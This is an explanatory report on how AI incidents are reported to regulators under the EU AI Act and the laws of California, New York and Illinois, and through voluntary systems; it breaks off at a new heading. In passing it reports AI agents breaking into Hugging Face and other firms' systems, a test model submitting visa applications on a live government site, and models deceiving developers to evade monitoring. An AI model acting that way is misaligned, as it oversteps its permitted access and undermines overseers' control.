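# Reporting AI incidents to regulators: the channels open to outsiders, and who can trigger a review

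## What an incident report is and what it asks a regulator to do

An AI incident report is an account, sent to a public authority or another outside body, of an event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system caused harm or nearly did. Developers, their employees, outside testers, other businesses and ordinary users can all write one. A few jurisdictions now require AI developers to report certain incidents by a deadline, usually under threat of a fine. Everyone else reports by choice, and what the authority owes them varies widely by jurisdiction.

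The practice comes from other industries. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) traces its formal start in American medicine to 1962, when Congress required drug companies to report adverse reactions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Airlines, carmakers and hospitals now have similar duties. The duties are more recent for AI. The EU included them in its AI Act in 2024, California followed in September 2025 with *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), or SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists the EU as the only jurisdiction with such a mandate as of May 2026, but this omits California and China. A 2023 Chinese regulation requires companies to report illegal content to the government and to give users a way to report problems,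 according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025).

### Incidents, near misses and four ways of filing

An AI incident is, broadly, an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, and definitions differ on whether it counts as an incident. Wei and Heim include near misses. The OECD, whose AI definitions many governments borrow, reserves "AI incident" for actual harm and calls events that could cause harm "AI hazards", as *Name it to tame it* explains. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared the main definitions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* and found that the EU's also requires actual harm, while California's includes one kind of event, a model deceiving its developer, even if no one has been hurt.

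A reporting rule that covers only harm misses most of what goes wrong. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. They also distinguish harmful and harmless events from flaws, which are defects in a system that have not yet led to any event. A researcher who gets a chatbot to give a dangerous answer in a test has found a flaw.

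Suppose a chatbot tells a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, to treat his sore knee with daily ibuprofen. The two drugs together can cause serious bleeding. He follows the advice and ends up in hospital.

His daughter writes to the authority, arguing that the company broke the law by letting its chatbot give such advice and asking for an investigation. This is a complaint, a filing that alleges a breach of law and asks the authority to act.

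In another town, a customer gets the same answer, and a pharmacist catches the mistake at the counter. She fills in a form describing what happened, without accusing anyone. This is a voluntary report of a near miss. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, would call it "citizen reporting", its term for voluntary reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs.

When a compliance officer at the developer hears from the hospital and files a report because the law requires the company to, the report is mandatory. Whether the law requires one in this case depends on the jurisdiction. Serious harm to one person's health can be enough under the EU's definition, if the Act's reporting duty covers the chatbot, but one man's hospital stay would fall far short of California's threshold.

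The last filing comes from an engineer on the developer's safety team, who knows that the mistake turned up in testing and that managers released the product anyway. An insider's account of wrongdoing or danger in the organisation is a whistleblower report, and people usually need legal protection before they will make one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study requested by California's governor, defines that protection as safeguards against retaliation, generally for employees. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, California has extended it to cover warnings of catastrophic risk as well as reports of broken laws.

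An authority would need the company's report to know that anyone had been hurt, and without the pharmacist's form it might never learn about the tests.

### Who reports, and to whom

Six kinds of reporter come up again and again:

- The developer trained the model and holds the logs, the test results and the messages from unhappy users.
- An employee of the developer may know what the company knew, and when.
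- An evaluator or auditor tests the model or checks the company's practices, sometimes under a contract that limits what it may disclose.
- A downstream company builds its own product on somebody else's model. It sees the product fail but usually cannot see why the model behaved as it did.
- An affected company suffers the damage without having chosen the system, for instance when another firm's AI agent gets into its servers.
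- A member of the public may be the user, a relative, a doctor, a journalist or an academic.

On the receiving side, five bodies matter most in the EU, California and New York:

- The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models and on some AI systems. Providers of the models that pose "systemic risk" report serious incidents to it.
- National market surveillance authorities check whether AI systems on the EU market comply with the Act. They are the address for serious incidents involving high-risk systems and for complaints that someone has infringed the Act.
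- Cal OES, the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, takes reports under SB 53 from the public and from frontier developers, the companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations.
- DIGIT, an office inside New York's Department of Financial Services, implements the RAISE Act and has already opened its portal, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.
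- The attorneys general of the two states take companies to court. California's also receives reports from developers' employees, and New York's announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026.

Private databases also collect reports, and the best known is the AI Incident Database. Their editors can publish a case but cannot make a company answer for it. Wei and Heim doubt that such databases do much for accountability beyond raising public awareness.

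### From detection to feedback

An incident can be reported only after someone notices it. AI companies screen conversations automatically, run slower checks on the ones that the filters flag, and periodically review their logs. The warfarin conversation could pass all these checks, because it would look like any other exchange about a sore knee and the bleeding happened at home. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were faults in running the service, so the share for injuries could be quite different, but Sidhu and colleagues add that some harms with diffuse effects may come to light only through the people affected. The problem is worse with AI agents, which act on websites and other companies' systems. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that the downstream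 effects of agents may be invisible to the firms that run them.

Filing is quick. A California report gives the date of the incident, why it qualifies as a "critical safety incident" (the state's legal term for what developers must report), a short plain description, and whether it arose from the developer's internal use of a model. New York asks for the same four items, which are listed in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. A developer's lawyers can routinely explain why an event qualifies, but a member of the public may be unable to tell, for example, whether a model got round its developer's monitoring. In California, developers and the public can both use the confidential portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Developers may amend a report as they learn more, and Wei and Heim think this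 kind of phased approach, with notice first and findings later, may suit severe AI incidents.

Next, someone must sort the reports: throw out the spurious ones, match duplicates and pass each case to an agency that can deal with it. The warfarin case could belong with a health regulator, a consumer protection agency or an AI authority. In the United States, the Coast Guard's National Response Center is a single point of contact for a range of accidents, and its staff send reports of environmental damage to the Environmental Protection Agency and train accidents to the Federal Railroad Administration. In cybersecurity, by contrast, Wei and Heim note that 22 federal agencies have set up at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. Bommasani and colleagues mention an estimate that running the federal government's mandatory cyber incident reporting and reviewing the reports would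 cost billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to far exceed the cost.

Regulatory review comes after that, when the authority assesses whether to use its powers to investigate, order changes or impose fines. An official can read and file a report without starting a review.

The body that receives a report may not be the one that acts on it. Cal OES cannot fine anyone. It can pass a report on to other state agencies, the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which SB 53 caps at $1 million per violation. Regulators also don't always need an AI law to act. Gailmard and colleagues point out that the FDA, the Federal Trade Commission and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) already have recall or enforcement powers that cover AI products, but lack information about where those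 products fail.

Many reporting systems are weakest at giving feedback, which can go to the person who reported, the company or the whole industry. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an anonymised, aggregated summary each year for the legislature and the governor, but the reports themselves stay exempt from the state's public records law. To learn from incidents, somebody also has to investigate the cause, design a fix and check that it worked. Wei and Heim judge that AI has no settled methods for this yet. CSET has proposed an independent agency to investigate the causes of significant AI incidents, much as safety boards do in transport.

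### Why a regulator needs outsiders

Developers hold most of the evidence. Gailmard and colleagues attribute regulators' disadvantage to thin in-house expertise, poor visibility into proprietary systems and companies' use of trade secrecy. As an example, they cite a public warning in 2023 by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that advanced AI could create biosecurity risks. The internal studies behind the warning stayed unpublished. Regulators' smaller budgets add to this disadvantage. The US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million for 2024, while Amazon's investment in Anthropic alone came to $4 billion.

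A developer also has reasons not to report an incident. People and companies that decide against reporting commonly cite fear of liability, and firms that expect a lawsuit sometimes choose to keep fewer records. A legal duty to report does not remove this motive. When NHTSA investigated possible car defects under vague disclosure rules, some manufacturers denied that the defects existed or that they were related to safety. Wei and Heim report that one of them later recalled its cars for the problems the agency had identified.

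Outsiders have less to lose by reporting an incident, but they also know much less about it. The daughter in the warfarin case knows what the chatbot told her father and what happened to him. She cannot tell whether the model or the app built on it was at fault, or how many other people got the same answer. She may also not think to tell a regulator. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. The service provider and manufacturer of a chatbot are often the same company, so most complaints will go to the party with the strongest reason to withhold them.

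By one estimate, device makers filing under legal duties supply about 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the FDA's central database, and a regulator that relied on volunteers would miss nearly all of these. That is a reason to focus mainly on companies, but the number of reports from a source is a poor guide to how much they add. US aviation officials learn of an estimated 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft, mostly through one central system. Air traffic service staff sent in 7% of the reports and added detail to another 7% that had also come from elsewhere. Bommasani and colleagues argue that citizens, journalists, academics and civil society are often the first to identify a technology's harms, but they give no figure.

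### Four questions about standing

Lawyers use "standing" for a person's entitlement to bring a matter before a court. Someone who reports to a regulator needs more than that from the word, because a right to file is worth little if the authority may ignore the filing. It helps to ask four things of any channel:

1. May this person file?
2. Must the authority answer?
3. Must it decide, and by when?
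4. Can a court check the decision?

Under California's SB 53, any "member of the public" who believes that a frontier model has caused a critical safety incident may report it, even if the incident did not harm them.

Nobody has to answer her. Cal OES has no duty under the Act to acknowledge her report or to say what became of it. An employee who raises a concern through a large frontier developer's internal process is better placed, because the company must send a monthly update on its investigation. (A "large" developer is one with more than $500 million in annual revenue.)

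Cal OES "shall review" incident reports from frontier developers but "may review" reports from the public. The Act sets no deadline for either and does not require a review to end in a finding. The annual summary covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, so a public report that officials never review will not be counted in it.

SB 53 gives an outsider who reports an incident no way to challenge Cal OES in court for leaving the report unread, and she cannot sue the developer for the penalty herself. New York's law also gives private individuals no right to sue, according to IRMI. An employee who reports a danger can sue under SB 53 over retaliation by the employer, but the court would not review how Cal OES handled the incident.

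## Reports that developers must file

Before California's SB 53, the major AI developers published safety frameworks voluntarily. The California Legislature found that not all disclosed enough, or consistently enough, and concluded that reporting had to be mandatory. New York copied that finding into its own law nearly word for word, and Illinois followed California's model. The EU based its reporting duties on its product safety rules.

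Each of these laws sets a trigger for reporting, a deadline, the required contents and a penalty. The triggers differ most, so a company may have to report an event to the AI Office in Brussels within days but not in California at all.

### California

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and places the duty on every frontier developer. A company becomes one as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 computing operations, and later fine-tuning counts towards that number. It must report any "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

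- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does), changes them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

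"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

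Under these definitions, the theft of a frontier model's weights would not by itself require the developer to file a report with the state unless someone was hurt. The Act does not define "loss of control", so the developer is the first to judge whether an agent that ignored its instructions was out of control. Deception is the only trigger that requires no harm, but it is also the hardest for an outsider to notice because the evidence is usually in the developer's logs.

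California officials have already applied the definition to a prominent case, in which agents belonging to the AI company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They said the break-in did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for the research centre GovAI.

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to Cal OES. When an incident puts someone in imminent danger of being killed or seriously hurt, the developer has only 24 hours to warn an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. The most urgent warnings may therefore not go to Cal OES first. The state's form has only four items, so the report can be brief.

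Large developers must also file a report that does not depend on an incident. Every three months, they must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of frontier models. A developer may set a different schedule if it is reasonable and the developer tells Cal OES in writing.

SB 53 requires "a frontier developer" to report incidents, but its civil penalty of up to $1 million applies only to "a large frontier developer". A start-up with little revenue that trains a frontier model must therefore report its incidents, but the Act sets no fine if it doesn't. SB 53 leaves other laws in place, so the state might still bring a case under one of them.

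### New York, Illinois and Washington

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final version on 27 March 2026. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the amendment adopted California's thresholds for computing power and revenue. The act also has the same four types of critical safety incident as California's law.

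New York's deadline is much shorter than California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives a frontier developer 72 hours to report to the state's AI office, DIGIT. The 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company in California could argue that it had not yet "discovered" an incident while its engineers were still looking into an event. That argument would be harder to make in New York, where the 72 hours can start before the company reaches a conclusion. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger also applies, and Wiley points out that a developer that has warned the police must still report to the office within 72 hours.

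A large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Here too, smaller frontier developers must report but face no fine. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. DIGIT can itself impose a penalty of $1,000 a day on a large developer that fails to file a required statement of its ownership and contacts, or files a false one. The office also has a general power to write rules and may consider requiring more information after an incident, so New York's reports could become more detailed than California's without a new statute.

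Illinois joined the two states when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The Act uses the same four types of incident, 72-hour deadline and 24-hour rule. It also adopts New York's penalties, which again apply only to large developers. Most of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

Reports in Illinois go simultaneously to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General, and both must review them. The Attorney General's review matters because no other official can sue. California's Office of Emergency Services does not have to forward reports to that state's Attorney General, and New York's office is only required to consider doing so.

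Illinois was also the first state to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The annual audits begin in 2028 and check compliance with the Act's section on safety frameworks, not the separate section on incident reports. An auditor could still find an unreported incident, because a company must follow its own framework, which must describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents.

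Congress has imposed no comparable duty. A 2024 House bill, the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, would only have had the National Institute of Standards and Technology study whether voluntary reports of AI safety incidents were needed, and it lapsed at the end of that Congress. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described federal regulation as unlikely because President Trump wants to speed up AI development.

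Each of the three state laws lets a developer comply by meeting a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent or stricter, although developers would still have to send New York a copy of every report. A federal law could also displace the state duties. Wiley describes the RAISE Act as in tension with the Trump administration's push for one federal law instead of a patchwork of state ones, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress replaced the state laws without including a reporting duty, reporting would again be voluntary for American developers.

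### The European Union

The AI Act contains two separate reporting duties. Article 73 covers providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets access to essential services. Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

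A "serious incident" under the Act is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A hiring system that illegally discriminates can therefore cause a serious incident without physically hurting anyone, and the state laws have no equivalent.

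The European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. They must report immediately after establishing a causal link between their system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally no later than 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. The provider must then investigate and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes.

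For the most advanced models, Article 55 requires only that providers report "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The actual number of days comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the European Commission published in July 2025. Providers that have not signed it must show that they comply by other adequate means. The two timetables run largely in parallel:

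| What the incident led to | Article 73: high-risk systems | Code of Practice: systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | 15 days |

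Under the Code, the deadline for the first report is counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then file a final report within 60 days. These reports cover much more than the American forms. They include the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the company's response and, eventually, an analysis of the root cause.

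The five-day deadline would cover the stolen weights that fall outside California's law. It would also cover a cyberattack by an AI agent if the breach was serious. The Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity, so the Code adds to the Act on this point.

The case of the man who took ibuprofen with his warfarin would probably fall under the Code as well. A general chatbot is unlikely to count as a high-risk system, but if the model behind it carries systemic risk, the provider would have to report his hospital stay within 15 days of learning that the model was involved, though it may never learn this.

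#### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The date when Article 73 starts to matter is less clear than the statute suggests. The European Commission gave August 2026 when it announced its draft guidance. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act and delayed many of its rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* does not list Article 73 among the delayed provisions, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

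The Omnibus did, however, postpone the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, along with the main obligations on their providers. Both now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, education and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety legislation. Until then, the reporting duty applies to almost no systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems for uses such as employment that are already on the market by December 2027 will face the high-risk requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards.

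Article 55's obligations have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU sets timeline for AI transparency rules as deepfake scrutiny escalates* gives that date for national authorities too. The Commission can fine a general-purpose model provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Member states set the detailed rules on penalties for high-risk providers.

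The Omnibus also changed who receives some of the reports. According to Orrick, the AI Office now has sole responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for those that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines. It receives the serious incident reports for these systems instead of national authorities. A company that trains a model and sells a high-risk product based on it will therefore report serious incidents with either one to the AI Office.

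The European Commission has apparently not finished its guidelines on Article 73, which the Act required by August 2025. It published a draft that September, with a reporting template, and took comments until 7 November. In the summer of 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no final version had appeared. The draft does not cover systemic-risk models, which have had their own template since 4 November 2025. For AI in financial services, the law firm A&O Shearman reads the draft as requiring extra reports only for incidents that involve fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan decisions.

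### What a fine is worth

California's maximum fine is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to be fined. Whether a fine of that size changes a company's behaviour depends on how likely the company is to be caught. A simple calculation with invented probabilities illustrates how much this matters.

Take a firm that weighs only money. Reporting an incident costs it C, which covers lawyers, staff time and whatever trouble the report brings. If the firm keeps quiet, there is a probability p that someone finds out and the firm pays a fine F, so silence costs it p × F on average. The firm reports only if:

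C < p × F

If the fine F is $1 million and the chance p of being found out is 5%, the expected fine, p × F, is $50,000. A firm that expects a report to cost more than that stays silent. If p is 50% and the fine is unchanged, the expected fine rises to $500,000, and the firm will report many incidents that it would otherwise have hidden.

Outside reporters raise p, the probability that a hidden incident comes to light. Suppose the authority alone would uncover 5% of hidden incidents, and an employee, an evaluator, a company that suffered damage and a member of the public each have a 10% chance of reporting any given one. If these chances are independent, p rises from 5% to 1 − 0.95 × 0.9⁴, or about 38%. The firm would then report whenever doing so cost less than about $377,000. Real reporters often learn of the same incidents and miss the same ones, so the gain would be smaller.

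There is some evidence that outsiders help bring AI incidents to light. GovAI observes that when AI agents recently broke into other companies' systems, the public learned of it from independent research, AI firms' disclosures, the breached companies and government evaluators. This does not prove that any developer broke a reporting law. Some of the events fell outside the laws' definitions, and states keep filed reports secret, so a developer could have reported an incident without the public knowing.

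The formula omits several factors. The expected fine is lower than p × F, because courts can set a fine below the cap and the Attorney General must first prove that the event met the definition and that the company knew of it. But a company that hides an incident also risks lawsuits, lost customers and the regulator's distrust. Reporting can bring lawsuits too, and fear of them raises C. Many companies also obey the law without making this calculation, and an engineer who has to sign off on a false account may refuse.

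The expected fine also rises with the number of laws broken. From January 2027, one unreported incident could breach the rules of California, New York and Illinois, with a combined maximum fine of $3 million for first violations. At a 5% chance of discovery, the expected fine is up to $150,000, three times the figure for California alone. European fines can be much larger. For a provider with €10 billion in turnover, a 3% fine would be €300 million, and the expected fine at a 5% chance of paying is €15 million.

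Under these laws, a smaller frontier developer in the three states faces no fine, however closely outsiders watch it. No developer faces a fine for an event that falls outside the legal definition either, so the definition matters at least as much as the size of the fine.

### Which events should count

GovAI's brief argues that the definitions are too narrow, because future incidents could reveal important safety failures without triggering any duty to report them or to tell other developers what investigators learned. It recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. It adds that the EU does not require an independent outside investigation of incidents either.

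In California, SB 53 does not limit critical safety incidents to released models, and its reporting form includes a question about internal use. Most laboratory incidents still fall outside the law because it requires injury or catastrophic risk. In the EU, Article 73 applies only to systems on the Union market. A rule requiring developers to report near misses would therefore cover most laboratory incidents in California, but the EU would also need to extend its rules to models that a company uses only in-house.

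The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, warns that broad reporting triggers discourage early sharing. The concern is plausible under a rule like New York's, which gives developers 72 hours to report once they learn certain facts. An engineer who finds something odd might want to ask engineers at another company whether they have seen it. Her employer's lawyers will want to read the message first if it could later serve as evidence that the company knew of a reportable incident, and she may not send it. Broad triggers also produce more reports, and an agency with few technical staff could miss the serious ones.

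The Forum's members would have to file the extra reports, so they have an interest in narrow definitions. That interest does not make their argument wrong, but the argument applies mainly to reports that carry a penalty. A state could fine companies for hiding injuries and let them report near misses without risking a fine, and GovAI itself recommends a trial of safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. The harder disagreement is over whether companies would report near misses if they faced no consequences for failing to.

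California is moving towards a wider definition of reportable incidents. In September 2026, according to Jefferson Public Radio, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend the reporting duty to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including the recent break-ins. The recommendations, published on 18 November, propose more incident reporting, independent testing and a state power to order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The existing definition stands until the legislature changes it.

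Critics of the EU's draft guidance also say it misses incidents that several AI systems cause by interacting. For example, three companies' purchasing agents might trade with one another and, within an hour, buy up a region's supply of a hospital drug. Each agent would have followed its instructions, and each provider would see only normal orders in its own logs. Reporting under Article 73 depends on whether a provider's system has a causal link to the harm, and all three providers could honestly answer that they have not found one. Including near misses would not solve this, because no company would recognise the event as its own. GovAI has proposed more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator and rules on what data developers must keep, which would at least allow someone to reconstruct the events afterwards.

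## Voluntary reporting and how its design differs

A legal duty to report covers only events that the law defines and that a company recognises as its own. Voluntary reporting can capture some of the others, such as near misses, injuries too minor for the statute, and failures that only an outsider noticed. Because the law doesn't require these reports, a voluntary system has to give people another reason to make them.

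### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, dams and pesticides. They describe each system by seven choices:

1. The policy goal is either learning how to prevent the next event or accountability for harm that has already happened.
2. The reporter may be a user, a victim, an employee, a company or an unconnected third party. The receiver may be a company, an industry body or a government agency, and some agencies have no regulatory powers.
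3. The incident may concern safety (the system harms people), security (people attack the system) or rights (the system infringes someone's legal or human rights).
4. The stage of risk runs from a hazard, such as a hidden defect, through a situation that exposes people to it, to a near miss and finally to harm.
5. Reporting is either compulsory or voluntary.
6. The reporter's identity may be open, confidential or anonymous.
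7. After a report, the receiver may share the information with other bodies, publish it, audit the company or take regulatory action.

A typical mandatory system and a typical voluntary one differ on all seven:

| Design choice | Typical mandatory system | Typical voluntary system |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Accountability | Learning |
| Reporter and receiver | A company reports to its regulator | An individual reports to a body that cannot punish anyone |
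| Type of incident | The types that the law lists | Mostly safety, broadly defined |
| Stage of risk | Serious harm | Near misses and hazards as well as harm |
| Compulsion | A legal duty with a penalty | None, but often some legal protection for the reporter |
| Anonymity | The regulator knows who filed | Confidential or anonymous |
| Action afterwards | Audits, orders and fines | Warnings and shared lessons |

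Each design choice tends to constrain the others. A government that wants accountability must be able to fine companies that hide incidents, and courts will not uphold a fine unless the law made clear what the company should have reported. Deaths and serious injuries are easier to define than close calls, so the duty to report tends to cover deaths and serious injuries. The authority also has to know who filed, since it may need to inspect the company.

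Serious accidents alone don't give a government enough to learn from. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harm. Often the only witness to a near miss is the person who made the mistake, and no inspector could prove that she kept quiet about it, so a penalty for silence would achieve little. She is more likely to report it if she trusts that nobody will use the report against her. A voluntary system therefore promises confidentiality and sends her report to a body that has no power over her career and cannot fine her employer, so it can do little with the report except warn other people.

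Wei and Heim found that few systems serve both goals, and suggest that a government wanting both may need to build two. They also warn that a regulator may avoid inviting reports if a large number of them would make it look bad.

The type of incident mainly affects what happens after the report. Publishing details of a safety hazard helps others avoid it, but publishing details of a security weakness can help attackers exploit it.

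Real systems often mix the two columns. California's law makes frontier developers report serious incidents, but to an emergency office that cannot fine them.

### Aviation: a receiver that does not enforce

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), the usual model for voluntary reporting, began in 1975 and had received more than two million reports by 2023. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American pilots and can suspend them, handed operation of the system to NASA, which does not regulate airlines.

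Suppose a pilot descends below the altitude that air traffic control assigned to her, and corrects the mistake before any other aircraft comes near. She sends a report to NASA, where staff remove identifying details before adding it to the database. With certain exceptions, the FAA cannot use the report to take action against her. If the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, under its policy she can usually still avoid a fine or suspension if she broke the rule inadvertently and filed within ten days, although the finding that she broke the rule stands. This limited immunity does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

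According to Wei and Heim, the Aviation Safety Reporting System regularly produces feedback on hazards and has revealed information that no other source had. They attribute its success to its legal protections, NASA's independence and the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design. NASA can warn the FAA about a dangerous runway layout but cannot order a change, and a pilot who files a report has no right to a decision.

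The Federal Railroad Administration copied the model, with NASA again receiving the reports. Only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies joined, and some later left because they thought the system ineffective. Confidentiality and an independent body to receive reports were evidently not enough without the industry's support.

Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI. AI developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical information about their models. Aviation incidents stay within one industry, while a chatbot can cause harm in a hospital, a bank or a school. Labour unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions. The FAA also works very closely with the industry it regulates, and similar closeness in AI could lead officials to put companies' interests first.

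### Medical devices: two streams into one regulator

The FDA takes both compulsory and voluntary reports about medical devices. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, normally within 30 days, and hospitals have narrower duties. Doctors and patients may report through MedWatch, which also takes reports about medicines and has different forms for different groups.

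Unlike a pilot, a patient can report directly to the agency that enforces the rules, because a patient has usually done nothing the FDA could punish. Doctors have more reason to hesitate, since a report may expose their own mistake. In one survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports for a lawsuit. They were predicting their own behavior, so the real effect may be smaller.

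Manufacturers file about 90% of the reports, according to a 2015 estimate. Patients and doctors see what happens after the device leaves the factory, so they add information that manufacturers lack. Wei and Heim cite evidence that letting the public report to regulators improves product safety, especially where regulators can act on the reports. But filing a report doesn't give a patient the right to an investigation.

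MedWatch could already receive a report about the man who took ibuprofen with his warfarin, and his doctor could describe the bleeding as a drug reaction. But the FDA would learn nothing about the chatbot unless she also asked where he got the advice and included the answer in the report.

### Public databases of AI incidents

Voluntary databases of AI incidents have existed for years, but no government agency runs the main ones. The AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Vulnerability Database all invite submissions from the public, filter them and publish the results. In October 2025, the AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents, supported by about 5,300 reports, many of them news stories. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which started in 2023, uses software rather than volunteers to search the web for news coverage of AI incidents and classify it.

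These databases show what kinds of things go wrong, but they rarely contain enough information to explain why, because an editor working from a newspaper article cannot examine the developer's logs. Wei and Heim note that most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society, and contrast this with an American database of dam failures, which draws on federal programmes, dam engineers and professional organisations.

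No authority has to respond to an entry in any of the databases. This includes the OECD's monitor, even though the OECD's members are governments.

Developers also share information privately. In March 2025, the member firms of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement covering vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes. The Forum credits the first year of sharing with concrete improvements at member firms. It has so far piloted the exchange only among its members and is exploring how to share information with governments.

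### The US federal process

Several bipartisan bills in Congress would require AI developers to report incidents, as Tam notes in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, but none has passed. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would require the largest developers to report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce and override some state laws on incident reporting.

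The White House has started with a voluntary process. On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force. That month Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website after a practice copy of the form failed to load. The task force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

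No statute backed the "must." *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the task force, at its first formal meeting in mid-October, asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents. The task force has 120 days to send the president its recommendations, so they are due in February 2027. Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, has said it is considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*.

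#### What the agencies ask developers to report

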